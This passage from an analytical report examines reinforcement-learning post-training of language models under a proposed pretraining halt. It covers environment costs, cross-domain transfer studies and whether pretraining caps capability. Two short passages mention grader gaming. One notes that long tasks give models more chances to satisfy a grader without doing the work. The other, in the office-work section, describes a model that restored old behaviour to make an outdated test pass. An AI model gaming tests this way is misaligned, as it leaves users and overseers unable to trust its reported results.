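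Estimates of spending on environments vary widely. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on them in the following year. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an analysis by the investment firm Wing VC, estimates that Anthropic was spending tens of millions of dollars a year with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments. Both figures could be right, since the larger one was a plan and may have covered more. Wing VC expected spending to grow three- to fivefold going into 2026.

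Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that developers should pay for better tasks because the compute used on each one costs so much. Mechanize, which sells such tasks, assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens, or $480 per task for each training run and $2,400 over five runs. It takes the figure of 64 attempts from DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek describes 16 attempts per question, which would reduce the total to $600. The token price also looks like what a customer pays, and a developer's own costs are probably lower. Even at $600, though, saving $50 on a task would not be worth getting one with faulty tests.

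Long tasks use up a compute cap quickly. MIRI's cap allows a model like DeepSeek-V3 34 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each, enough for about 2.1 million tasks at 16 attempts per task. If each attempt took 500,000 tokens, the cap would cover only about 42,000 tasks. Mechanize cites an Epoch AI finding that the length of attempts is growing about fivefold a year, so the cap would cover fewer tasks each year even if the model stayed the same size.

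Developers would probably accept this, because many of the abilities they still want to add involve longer work. But a model that spends a month on a project and gets only a pass or a fail learns very little from a great deal of computation. Scoring partial progress would give it more to learn from. Extra tests can do some of this scoring for a program. For a research project or the care of a patient over several weeks, somebody has to decide what counts as progress, and the model will have many more chances to satisfy the grader without doing the job well.

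## Whether gains in one domain carry over to others

Ord's best guess was that reinforcement learning teaches narrow skills in depth but adds little breadth. Researchers can test this by training a model with general skills in a single domain, then comparing it with the starting model in other domains. Training in mathematics often helps with programming, and vice versa, but there is little sign that training in either helps with law or finance. Very few experiments have tested whether training in medicine helps in other domains.

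### Software repair, tested on mathematics

Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (*SWE-RL*, 2025) trained Meta's general model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct only to fix bugs. The tasks came from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. For each task, the model received a bug report and the relevant files and had to write a fix. A simple program scored each fix from 0 to 1 by how closely its text matched the fix that the human programmers had accepted, or gave −1 if the format was wrong. Over 1,600 steps, the model made about 820,000 attempts. Even if every attempt had filled the 16,000-token limit, the run would have taken less than 10^22 FLOP, so under MIRI's draft treaty a developer could do such a run without approval.

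The team also used supervised fine-tuning on another copy of Llama. This copy was trained on bug fixes with written reasoning, which Llama had generated, and on general coding and conversation data. The table compares both copies with the starting model on other kinds of task.

| Test | Starting model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short functions | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
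| Programming with libraries, two versions | 28.4 and 29.1 | 25.7 and 24.3 | 28.4 and 29.1 |
| Working out a program's input | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| Working out a program's output | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| Mathematics, one answer format accepted | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| Mathematics, two answer formats accepted | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| MMLU (broad exam) | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

Most of the 10.5-point gain in mathematics came from answer formatting. The starting model often gave the right answer in the wrong format, and when the graders accepted a second common format, the gain shrank to 2.8 points. MMLU scores barely changed. Wei and colleagues list library use among the skills that improved, but its scores stayed the same. The large gains were in working out what a program does, which is close to what the model had practised.

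They also conclude that supervised fine-tuning made the model worse on average, but that depends on the same formatting question. Averaged over the five types of task, the fine-tuned copy fell from 63.2 to 61.8 with the strict mathematics score but rose from 64.7 to 65.4 with the lenient one. The copy trained with reinforcement learning scored higher with both.

### Mathematics training, by imitation and by trial

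Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) found a larger difference between the two methods in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They first tested more than 20 published reasoning models and found that most of those that had improved in mathematics did not improve elsewhere. The models trained with reinforcement learning did better outside mathematics than those trained on worked examples, but the models also differed in size, data and starting model.

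To remove those differences, the team trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter base model, on the same set of about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy was trained to imitate correct solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. The other generated its own solutions and was rewarded for correct final answers.

| Test | Starting model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
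|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Medical exam | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Conversation, common sense, instructions and false statements, average of four tests | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Both copies of the model improved greatly in mathematics and science. The copy trained by imitation lost more than half its score on the everyday language tests, while the copy trained by reinforcement learning improved on all of them. The second result is the best evidence that a developer can train a model hard on mathematics without damaging its other abilities.

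The study by Huan and colleagues is weaker evidence that mathematics training makes a model generally smarter. The starting model was a base model, which may know an answer without giving it in the form a test requires. Both training methods raised the planning score from 10.7 to over 65, which is hard to explain by better planning alone. Huan and colleagues measure transfer by dividing the average relative gain outside mathematics by the average relative gain in mathematics. Because the planning score started so low, it accounts for nearly nine tenths of the reinforcement learning model's relative gain on the four reasoning tests outside mathematics.

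The comparison also puts supervised fine-tuning at a disadvantage, because the training examples came from another model and contained only mathematics. Developers normally mix in general examples. Wei and colleagues did this, and their fine-tuned copy lost only about one point on MMLU. Reinforcement learning probably preserves a model's other skills better than supervised fine-tuning, but the gap would be smaller if the fine-tuning were done carefully.

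### Where the gains stop

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu et al., 2025) tested models in subjects further from mathematics, including law, finance and medicine. It used 16 tests to compare each of 18 published models with the model it was fine-tuned from. On average, reinforcement learning raised scores by 2.9 points in the domains a model had trained on and lowered them by 3.2 points elsewhere. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in code, but lost 0.3 points on the tests of law, finance, medicine and fact-checking.

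These averages come from very uneven results. Six of the 18 models improved outside their training domains, one by 24 points, and eight got worse inside them. Some scores also look like measurement failures. A general 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 3.3% on PubMedQA, a medical test with three possible answers, where guessing would score about 33%. The scoring program probably couldn't find an answer in most of the model's output. A version trained on finance then scored 1.3%. Hu and colleagues count this as evidence that finance training doesn't help with medicine, but the two scores mostly suggest that neither model was answering in the expected form.

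Their controlled experiment is more informative. They took three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's answers, and trained one on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge-heavy subjects, using 40,000 problems each. The mathematics copy improved by 3.1 points in mathematics and also got better at code, but it got worse at the knowledge-heavy subjects, and its average score outside mathematics fell by 1.8 points. The code copy also got worse at the knowledge-heavy subjects.

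When Hu and colleagues trained a different starting model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on mathematics, it gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 points elsewhere, and both gains were statistically significant. They stress that the gap between the change in mathematics and the change elsewhere was about five points for both models. But for someone deciding whether to allow such training, it matters more that the overall effect outside mathematics was a small loss for the other model and a small gain for this one.

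The copy trained on knowledge-heavy subjects improved in mathematics but got worse at questions in those subjects. Hu and colleagues suggest that these subjects require a broader kind of reasoning that includes mathematical reasoning. But if the copy had become better at that broader reasoning, it should also have improved in the subjects it was trained on, so something else may have raised its mathematics score.

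Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on six kinds of reasoning: mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles, tables and simulation (working out a program's input or output without running it). They trained a separate copy of each model on 3,000 examples from each domain. Scores in mathematics, code and science rose after training in other domains, but scores in logic, simulation and tables rose little unless the model had trained on those tasks. The pattern was the same at both sizes.

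Training in other domains raised scores on easier tests, such as school-level competition problems and short programs, much more than on the AIME and a harder programming test. Cheng and colleagues chose the saved copy of the model with the best average score across all the domains, not just the one it had trained on. This favours copies that did well elsewhere, so a developer who stopped training when scores in the target domain peaked might see less transfer.

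### Long office tasks and software engineering

Most work that developers want from AI now involves many steps and several programs, and an experiment on such work found transfer to a fairly distant domain. In *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which has 122 billion parameters and uses about 10 billion per token, on 363 office tasks, none of which involved software engineering. The model had to work with spreadsheets, documents, calendars, web pages and files, usually in 30 to 40 steps. A program checked the final files and gave credit for each requirement the model met.

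The model succeeded too rarely to learn from reinforcement learning alone, so the team began with supervised fine-tuning on 3,000 of the best attempts at the tasks by a stronger model, Kimi K2.6. The team then trained the model with reinforcement learning in one pass through the same tasks, with eight attempts at each.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 40 office tasks held out of training | 10.0% | 27.5% |
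| Toolathlon (varied tasks with many tools) | 22.2% | 31.8% |
| τ²-Bench (customer service with tools) | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| BFCL-V4 (calling software functions) | 55.7% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (fixing issues in real software) | 20.5% | 26.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (work on a command line) | 44.9% | 47.7% |

The software result is the most surprising. The model solved about 192 of 731 problems instead of 150, a difference that the choice of problems can't easily explain. The other results are weaker evidence of distant transfer. The office collection reused some of Toolathlon's tools and included command-line work, so those tests weren't entirely new to the model.

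By the rules of thumb, the whole run took roughly 4×10^19 FLOP, or about 1/2,500 of MIRI's post-training cap, not counting the stronger model's attempts. If other collections of office tasks worked as well, a developer could get gains across several domains with very little compute. But Mehta and colleagues ran the full training only once and give no confidence intervals. They also work at Surge AI, which supplies training data and so has an interest in showing that good tasks have broad benefits.

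The experiment also can't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, because the model first learned from a stronger one, Kimi K2.6. Kimi may have passed on habits useful in programming, even though it demonstrated only office work. Like other distillation, this might not help the best model during a halt.

A second pass over the same tasks brought no further improvement, and by the third pass the model was getting worse. Mehta and colleagues think more varied tasks would help more than repeating the same ones.

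Research on other long tasks also suggests that the choice of training environment matters. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) compared training environments for agents, which are models that act over many steps. It found that models kept more of their skill in other domains after training in environments where they had to read a lot at each step and plan a long way ahead. One example was Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that took about 44 steps. How realistic the environment was seemed to matter less. The study covered only four environments. It directly varied only the amount of information, so its finding about planning is a correlation.

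### Medical and scientific training

There is little evidence that training on medical tasks improves performance in other fields. *MedCalc-R1* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on medical calculations, with a reward that also checked whether the model had used the right formula. The trained model improved on GSM8K's school word problems and more so on GPQA. Both tests involve much calculation, so this is probably transfer from one kind of arithmetic to another. It doesn't show that practice at diagnosis would make a model better at programming or law.

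Training on mathematics raised the score of Huan and colleagues' model on a medical exam by 2.6 points. But in Hu and colleagues' experiment, the copy of the model trained on mathematics scored lower on a group of tests that included medicine. Huan and colleagues started with a base model, so some of its gain may come from learning to answer exam questions. Hu and colleagues' model had only 1.5 billion parameters and had already been trained to reason.

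Science looks more promising, at least for exam questions. Training on mathematics raised the GPQA score of Huan and colleagues' model from 42.6% to 57.7%, and Cheng and colleagues found gains in science after training in other domains. Like mathematics problems, these questions have one correct answer that a model can often reach through written reasoning. None of these studies tested different kinds of scientific work, such as planning an experiment or interpreting a messy result.

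*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) points out that researchers who use reinforcement learning to improve reasoning mostly train and test models in domains where a program can check the answers. Much of medicine lies outside these domains, so a company that trained a model to manage difficult medical cases would have little evidence about what else might improve.

### What might carry over

One explanation is that models learn to think for longer. Wei and colleagues' bug-fixing model began to recheck its first idea, try alternatives and divide problems into parts, and it did the same in mathematics. But longer answers can't fully explain the gains from reinforcement learning. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, answers grew longer during training on mathematics and science but shorter during training on code, logic and tables, and scores rose in all five. Nobody has yet held a trained model's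 answers to their original length and measured how much of the transfer disappears.

Models may also learn to check their work. In the office experiment, the share of software attempts in which the model ran a formal test rose from 37.5% to 73.3%, although such tests were never part of the reward. The model also reread the same information less often and made much smaller code changes. One would expect these habits to help with both office work and software.

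Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, interpret the same training run as having made the model better at staying on track. By this they mean choosing the right next goal, keeping an accurate picture of the situation, remembering the original request, and verifying the result. In one software task, an old test checked for the behaviour that the model had been told to change. The original model restored the old behaviour to make the test pass, while the trained model identified the test as out of date.

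The team looked mainly at tasks where the trained model succeeded and the original failed, so the examples were bound to make the trained model look more careful. The figures for all 731 software tasks avoid this problem, but they only show that the habits and the scores improved together. Ritchie and colleagues accept that the link is still a hypothesis. To test it, researchers could train one copy of the model on long office tasks and another on the same work cut into short, separate steps.

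A simpler explanation for some gains is that the model learned to finish tasks and present its answers properly. The reward for office tasks gave even poor attempts up to 0.4 points for using tools, using several different ones and ending normally. In an earlier round of tests, the model's score on Toolathlon's office tasks rose from 0% to 16.5%, and much of that gain could come from attempting work it used to abandon. Llama put 12.2% of its bug fixes in the right format before training and 95.6% afterwards. A hospital would value this reliability, but once a model has learned it, more training can't produce the same gain again.

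The smaller losses under reinforcement learning probably come from smaller changes to the model. Reinforcement learning mostly makes some of a model's existing ways of answering more likely, whereas imitating another model pushes it towards text it would rarely have written. Huan and colleagues measured the change in predicted probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero when two models give identical predictions. On instruction-following tests, the divergence was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after one form of supervised fine-tuning. When asked for a resignation email, a model trained with supervised fine-tuning inserted words such as "Hmm" and "Wait", as it might when solving an equation.

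Another of their measurements fits less well with the idea that small changes protect old skills. They compared patterns of activity inside the models and found an average shift of 36.9 on the everyday language tests after reinforcement learning, and 38.2 after fine-tuning on solutions with long reasoning. The shifts are nearly equal, but the model trained with reinforcement learning averaged 53.2 on those tests and the fine-tuned model 21.1, so the total amount of internal change doesn't predict how much a model forgets. Even if small changes protect old skills, they don't explain why some scores rise.

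It is unclear why some domains benefit and others don't. Hu and colleagues think that skills transfer between domains with similar reasoning, such as mathematics and code. But logic puzzles are at least as rigid as mathematics and gained little from training on it. Cheng and colleagues think that a domain benefits if it was common in the pretraining data, because any reinforcement learning then helps bring out what the model has already learned. That doesn't explain the results for law and medicine, which are presumably both common in pretraining data. A domain may need both conditions to benefit, but nobody has varied them separately.

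The studies disagree about whether models can improve much at working out programs' inputs and outputs without direct practice. Training on software repair raised Llama's scores on this skill by 11 to 14 points, but Cheng and colleagues found little gain without direct practice. Llama was larger than their models and trained on far more examples, so perhaps some kinds of transfer appear only in larger runs.

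### From small open models to frontier models

A frontier model during a halt would be much larger than most of these models and, unlike most of them, would already have had extensive post-training. The post-training may matter more than the size, because base models in these experiments gained partly by learning how to answer questions, which a finished model can already do. Wei and colleagues' Llama had already been trained to follow instructions, and it gained much less on distant tests than Huan and colleagues' base model did.

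Results for Qwen models are particularly hard to interpret because these models can improve even when the rewards are meaningless. Cheng and colleagues cite experiments in which models improved greatly at mathematics after receiving random rewards, rewards for wrong answers, or training on a single example. These effects were often strong in Qwen models and much weaker in other families. A Qwen model's improvement after training on science questions therefore doesn't prove that it learned anything from science. A fair experiment would train another copy of the model on the same questions with random rewards and count only the difference between the two.

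This objection doesn't rule out all the evidence. Wei and colleagues trained Llama, and so did Hu and colleagues in the experiment that found a small gain outside mathematics. The office model was a Qwen, but its score rose 17.5 points on held-out office tasks and only 5.8 points in software engineering, which at least fits the idea that it learned most about the work it practised. Still, too many studies use the Qwen family. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026), for example, used only Qwen2.5 models and one training algorithm.

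The limited evidence on model size doesn't clearly support the argument that transfer will be greater at the frontier because small models have too few general skills for training to strengthen. Cheng and colleagues found much the same pattern at 7 and 32 billion parameters, and among the published models that Hu and colleagues compared, larger ones pulled further ahead in their training domains than outside them. But all these models are far from the frontier. The largest model discussed here, the office model, showed some of the most distant transfer, though it had help from a stronger model.

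Longer training may also reduce transfer. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the gap between mathematics and everything else widened during training before levelling off. Cheng and colleagues compared a mixed set of mathematics problems with a harder one. The harder set raised the AIME score from 15.8% to 21.7%, but the model trained on it scored 73.1% at writing short programs, compared with 82.3% for the model trained on the mixed set. Frontier models need increasingly hard tasks, so this could become a real problem. The obvious remedy is to include some easier problems and other subjects in the training.

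Developers who wanted a better general model would train it on several domains anyway, not only on mathematics. Cheng and colleagues found that training on all six domains together worked about as well in each one as training on that domain alone, and sometimes better. Their 32-billion-parameter model scored 45.2% on logic puzzles about who lives in which house. Another group's model, trained from the same weights on mathematics, scored 0.5% on the puzzles but did better on the AIME, with 47.5% compared with 34.9%.

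Even this broad training had uncertain effects outside the six domains. Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on following instructions and on mixed tasks. Their 32-billion-parameter model beat its closest rivals, but by only 0.2 points in following instructions. Among four 7-billion-parameter models, theirs came third in following instructions and second on the mixed tasks.

A developer could raise general capability during a halt by training on one domain after another, even if skills transferred little between domains. Progress would be fastest where the developer had good tasks and reliable graders, and slower in work such as treating complicated illnesses. A halt that allowed only medical or scientific training would rule out this approach, so any broader improvement would have to come from transfer. Little of the evidence on transfer in the table concerns medicine.

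| Trained on | Tested on | Transfer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software repair | Mathematics | Found, but small | 2.8 points when graders accept two formats (Wei and colleagues) |
| Software repair | Broad exam | Not found | 0.3 points (Wei and colleagues) |
| Mathematics | Code | Found | 10.9 points in a base model (Huan and colleagues); also in a small reasoning model (Hu and colleagues) |
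| Mathematics | Science exams | Found | 15.1 points in a base model (Huan and colleagues) |
| Mathematics | Medicine | Unclear | 2.6 points on one exam (Huan and colleagues); a loss on a group of tests that included medicine (Hu and colleagues) |
| Mathematics or code | Law and finance | Not found | No gain on average across knowledge-heavy tests (Hu and colleagues) |
| Code | Working out what programs do | Conflicting | Large gain (Wei and colleagues); little gain (Cheng and colleagues) |
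| Other reasoning domains | Logic puzzles and tables | Little found | Models needed direct practice (Cheng and colleagues) |
| Office work | Software engineering | Found in one run | 5.8 points, including the effect of imitating a stronger model (Mehta and colleagues) |
| Medical calculation | School mathematics and science exams | Found | Gains on GSM8K and GPQA (*MedCalc-R1*) |
| Diagnosis and treatment | Code, law or office work | Untested in these studies | None |
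| Planning and interpreting experiments | Any other domain | Untested in these studies | None |

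## Whether the original pretraining sets a ceiling

A developer who trains an existing model on one domain after another may eventually reach a limit that only a new base model can raise. Researchers disagree about whether such a limit exists. Some, including OpenAI's Pachocki, think post-training only draws out abilities latent in the base model. Others think it can build skills that the base model lacks. A pretraining halt would hold back capability far more if the first view is right, because progress would stop once developers had drawn out all the latent abilities of their existing models.

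### One attempt or 256

Suppose a developer gives the same 100 problems to a base model and to a version of it trained with reinforcement learning. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 30% and the trained model solves 60%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves 80% at least once and the trained model solves 70%. Researchers call the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts pass@k, so these scores are pass@1 and pass@256.

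With one attempt per question, the trained model solves twice as many problems as the base model. But with repeated attempts, the base model can solve ten more of the problems than the trained model. This suggests that training made the model reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally, but left it unable to solve some others.

If a model solves a problem with probability p at each attempt, its chance of at least one success is:

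1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in one of every 100 attempts on average has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If it succeeds only once in 10,000, the chance falls to 2.5%. Pass@256 therefore detects rare skills but usually misses extremely rare ones. It can also count lucky guesses as successes, especially when the answer is a small whole number. A program that has to pass a set of tests is much harder to guess.

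### Base models that catch up

The best-known evidence for a ceiling comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared published models trained with reinforcement learning to the models they started from. The mathematics models were Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The study also covered models for programming and for mathematics problems with pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

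Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it as training went on.

| Training steps | New competition problems, 1 attempt | New competition problems, 256 attempts | Easier test (MATH500), 1 attempt | Easier test (MATH500), 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
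| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The team read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school word problems the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

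Yue and colleagues suggest that the base model's tendencies make learning possible but also limit it. A program learning Go can start from random moves and keep discovering better ones, but a language model chooses among far more possible continuations, and nearly all the unfamiliar ones are nonsense that earns no reward, so training mostly reinforces what the base model was already likely to write.

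The decline in their own experiment may be partly due to its small training set. At 128 problems per step, the model went through the 2,000 problems about 29 times in 450 steps. When the team compared six training algorithms, three left pass@256 on the new problems at or slightly above the base model's 69.1%. So narrowing isn't inevitable, though none of the six raised the score by more than 0.6 points.

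Others have seen the same pattern. In Qi and colleagues' experiments, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts fell sharply after four passes of reinforcement learning, while the proportion of correct attempts on solvable problems kept rising. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a single run on the newer Qwen3-14B in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%.

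### Longer training and new solutions

Liu and colleagues (2025) argued in *ProRL* that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its starting abilities if it runs long enough on tasks the model initially does badly. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned to reason by training on DeepSeek-R1's answers. To keep the model exploring, they dropped uninformative problems, penalised drift from a frozen reference copy, and periodically reset that copy.

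*The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) tested the released ProRL models question by question. Four of its eight authors had worked on ProRL, so they had little reason to make it look bad. They gave ProRL and its starting model the same number of attempts at each question, between 1,024 and 16,384 depending on the test. Of 3,404 questions, the second version of ProRL solved 48 that its starting model never solved, and failed on 175 that its starting model solved.

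Most of the 48 were outside mathematics. On three kinds of puzzle, the first version of ProRL stayed ahead of the starting model no matter how many attempts the test allowed. On other puzzles, the starting model caught up or overtook it when given more attempts. ProRL solved 96% of a set of hard graph-colouring problems at the first attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting puzzle, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model scored 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%.

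Reinforcement learning did find some new solutions, as Liu and colleagues said, but it lost more than three times as many. The losses matter less to a developer than the gains, because the developer can still use the starting model for problems the trained model can no longer solve. They matter more for future training, because a model that has stopped trying unusual approaches has fewer successes to learn from.

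The clearest case of a new skill comes from Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They turned Manufactoria, an old computer game about building robot-sorting factories, into a programming language that could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. One family of tasks asks for a factory that accepts a robot only if its tape contains a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B, a small general model that had already been post-trained, failed every one of these tasks in 128 attempts.

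Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because no attempt earned a reward. Sun and colleagues therefore began by rewarding each program for the share of tests it passed. After about 100 steps, the model still solved fewer than 1% of the tasks outright. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed almost flat for another 450 steps, or roughly 350,000 attempts. It then rose sharply, and the trained model eventually solved all the test tasks.

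This is hard to describe as drawing out an existing ability, although the base model could presumably already do parts of the task, such as following rules and keeping track of a sequence. The skill is also narrow, since one general method probably solves the whole family of problems. In a separate simulation of bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions of familiar tasks and some combinations of skills, but mostly failed when a task needed a qualitatively different approach. On Sun's earlier mathematics benchmark, *OMEGA* (2025), models scored near zero on problems of that kind, even after reinforcement learning.

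### Controlling what the base model had seen

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained their own 100-million-parameter models from scratch, as Qi and colleagues did. They pretrained the models on 10 billion tokens of artificial arithmetic problems. Each problem was a short story, for example about animals in a zoo, that took two to ten operations to solve. An answer counted as correct only if every step was right, which rules out lucky guesses.

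The team then applied reinforcement learning to problems of different lengths. On problems with up to ten operations, it improved pass@1 but never pass@128, which matches the result of Yue and colleagues. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, raised pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42 points. This training also helped with problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Training directly on problems of 17 to 20 operations worked less well, presumably because the model so rarely succeeded.

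These results largely reconcile the two sides. Yue and colleagues tested school and competition mathematics and common programming tasks, which are abundant on the web and therefore in the pretraining data. ProRL's lasting gains came on unusual puzzles. If the same holds for larger models, reinforcement learning during a halt would add more new ability in areas that pretraining covered thinly, such as notations for molecules, than in areas it covered well.

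A second experiment measured how much coverage the base model needs. The team put the same arithmetic into a different kind of story, for example about teachers in a school, and varied how often simple two-step versions appeared in pretraining. Reinforcement learning then used both kinds of story equally. If the new stories made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, the model never learned to handle them. If they made up 1%, it learned to solve them even when they required 20 operations. Pretraining apparently has to include the basic elements of a subject, but not difficult examples.

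The models of Zhang and colleagues are thousands of times smaller than frontier models and were trained only on arithmetic stories. The 1% figure probably won't carry over, because a large model may need a certain number of examples rather than a certain share. But the experiments show that both views can be true of the same model, because whether training sharpens an old skill or adds a new one depends on how hard the tasks are for that model.

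### New skills from old ones

If post-training creates skills mainly by combining existing ones, its limit depends on how readily models learn to combine them. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, studied this with functions that change strings of letters. One function might move the last letter to the front and another might switch to capitals, so together they turn "ward" into "DWAR". Through reinforcement learning, models that already knew the single functions learned to work out combinations they had never seen. Yuan and colleagues consider this ability a new skill.

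*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar experiment with chains of arithmetic problems, in which the benefit of reinforcement learning depended on the model's earlier fine-tuning. When that fine-tuning included some two-part chains, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Reinforcement learning brought no improvement when the fine-tuning included no chains, although the model could do each part separately. The paper acknowledges that this result conflicts with the findings of Yuan and colleagues.

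*Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) also shows how much the starting point matters. Reinforcement learning alone left accuracy below 3% on strings that needed four functions in a row. A warm-up on worked combinations accounted for most of the improvement, bringing accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. When the functions were limited to those that kept the length of the string, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 48% to 61%. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) found that worked examples of combined skills prepare a model better than examples of each skill on its own. Reinforcement learning could then separate the skills and recombine them in new ways.

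*Composition-RL* (2026) tested the idea on larger models by joining existing problems so that each depended on the answer to the one before. After training on pairs, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 69.4% on chains of three, compared with 40.3% for a copy trained on single problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the scores were 78.4% and 58.5%. These scores are averages over eight attempts, so they don't show whether the untrained models could have solved the same chains with enough tries.

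Every part was already in the model, as a strict defender of the elicitation view could point out, but this sets only a very loose limit on what fine-tuning can produce. In the same way, a programmer can write a long program using only commands they already know.

### A strict ceiling and a practical one

Strictly speaking, pretraining sets no ceiling. Wu and colleagues point out that a language model gives every possible token some probability, however small, so it could in principle write any correct solution by chance. A ceiling can therefore only be defined for a fixed number of attempts, and researchers have chosen numbers from 16 to 16,384.

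Users usually need a model to succeed on the first try. Suppose a base model solves a task once in 10,000 tries. A user would need about 23,000 tries for a 90% chance of seeing a solution, and would then have to find it among thousands of failures. A programmer with a good set of tests might manage that, but a doctor could not check 23,000 proposed diagnoses. If training raises the success rate to nine in ten, the user has a new capability, whatever the base model could have done in theory. The same is true of dangerous capabilities that worry regulators.

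Large training runs can produce correct answers that a model reaches only very rarely. DeepSeek-R1's first run made about 5.3 million attempts. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of success, about 530 would have succeeded, and training could have built on those. A test with 256 attempts per problem would have marked nearly all problems that hard as beyond the model.

Even if pass@256 were a true upper limit, fine-tuning could still improve models a lot. After 450 training steps, Yue and colleagues' model solved 28% of new competition problems in one attempt, while its base model could solve 69% in 256 attempts. All six algorithms they compared left a gap of more than 40 percentage points. None of these studies measured the gap for a frontier model, and it may be smaller there because developers have already done much more reinforcement learning. But if developers found better ways to close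 the gap, models could keep improving for years during a halt before reaching the ceiling.

### Raising the ceiling without a new base model

Continued pretraining is the most direct way to supply elements that a base model lacks. Zhang and colleagues compared reinforcement learning alone with next-token training on problems of 11 to 14 operations followed by reinforcement learning. At the same total compute, the combination did 10.8% better on the hardest problems. It worked best on those problems when a modest share of the compute went to next-token training and the rest to reinforcement learning.

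Seeding a new subject in this way need not take much compute. For DeepSeek-V3, training on 148 billion tokens, or 1% of the pretraining data, would take about 3.3×10^22 FLOP, a third of the post-training cap in MIRI's draft treaty. A halt that counted such training as pretraining would rule this out, and gaps in the original base model would then matter much more.

A better teacher can also expand what a model can do. Yue and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tested. During a halt, the strongest model could still learn from human experts or from a specialist model that is better in one field.

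Imitation can widen or narrow the range of problems a model can solve. Wu and colleagues trained two copies of a mathematics model on the same dataset. On one test, supervised fine-tuning raised pass@256 from 63% to 67%, while reinforcement learning lowered it to 55%. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that could search a small collection of articles. The questions needed two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 attempts and up to five rounds of searching, the starting model solved 77 of 100 questions, a copy fine-tuned on expert searches solved 73, and a copy trained with reinforcement learning solved 81.

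The reinforcement learning copy could solve five questions that the starting model could not and lost one, which could easily be chance. It could also solve nine questions that the other trained copy could not, and missed only one that the other could solve, a difference that is harder to dismiss. Zhai and colleagues found that the improvement came mainly from better use of search results.

Even without further training, a model that can search, run code and check its results can find facts it didn't learn in pretraining. It can't answer the film question with a single search, however many times it tries, because it has to know the director before it can look up the nationality. But learning to search may not help much with other tasks. In the same experiment, the copy trained with reinforcement learning solved 84 of 100 mathematics problems without tools, the same number as before that training.

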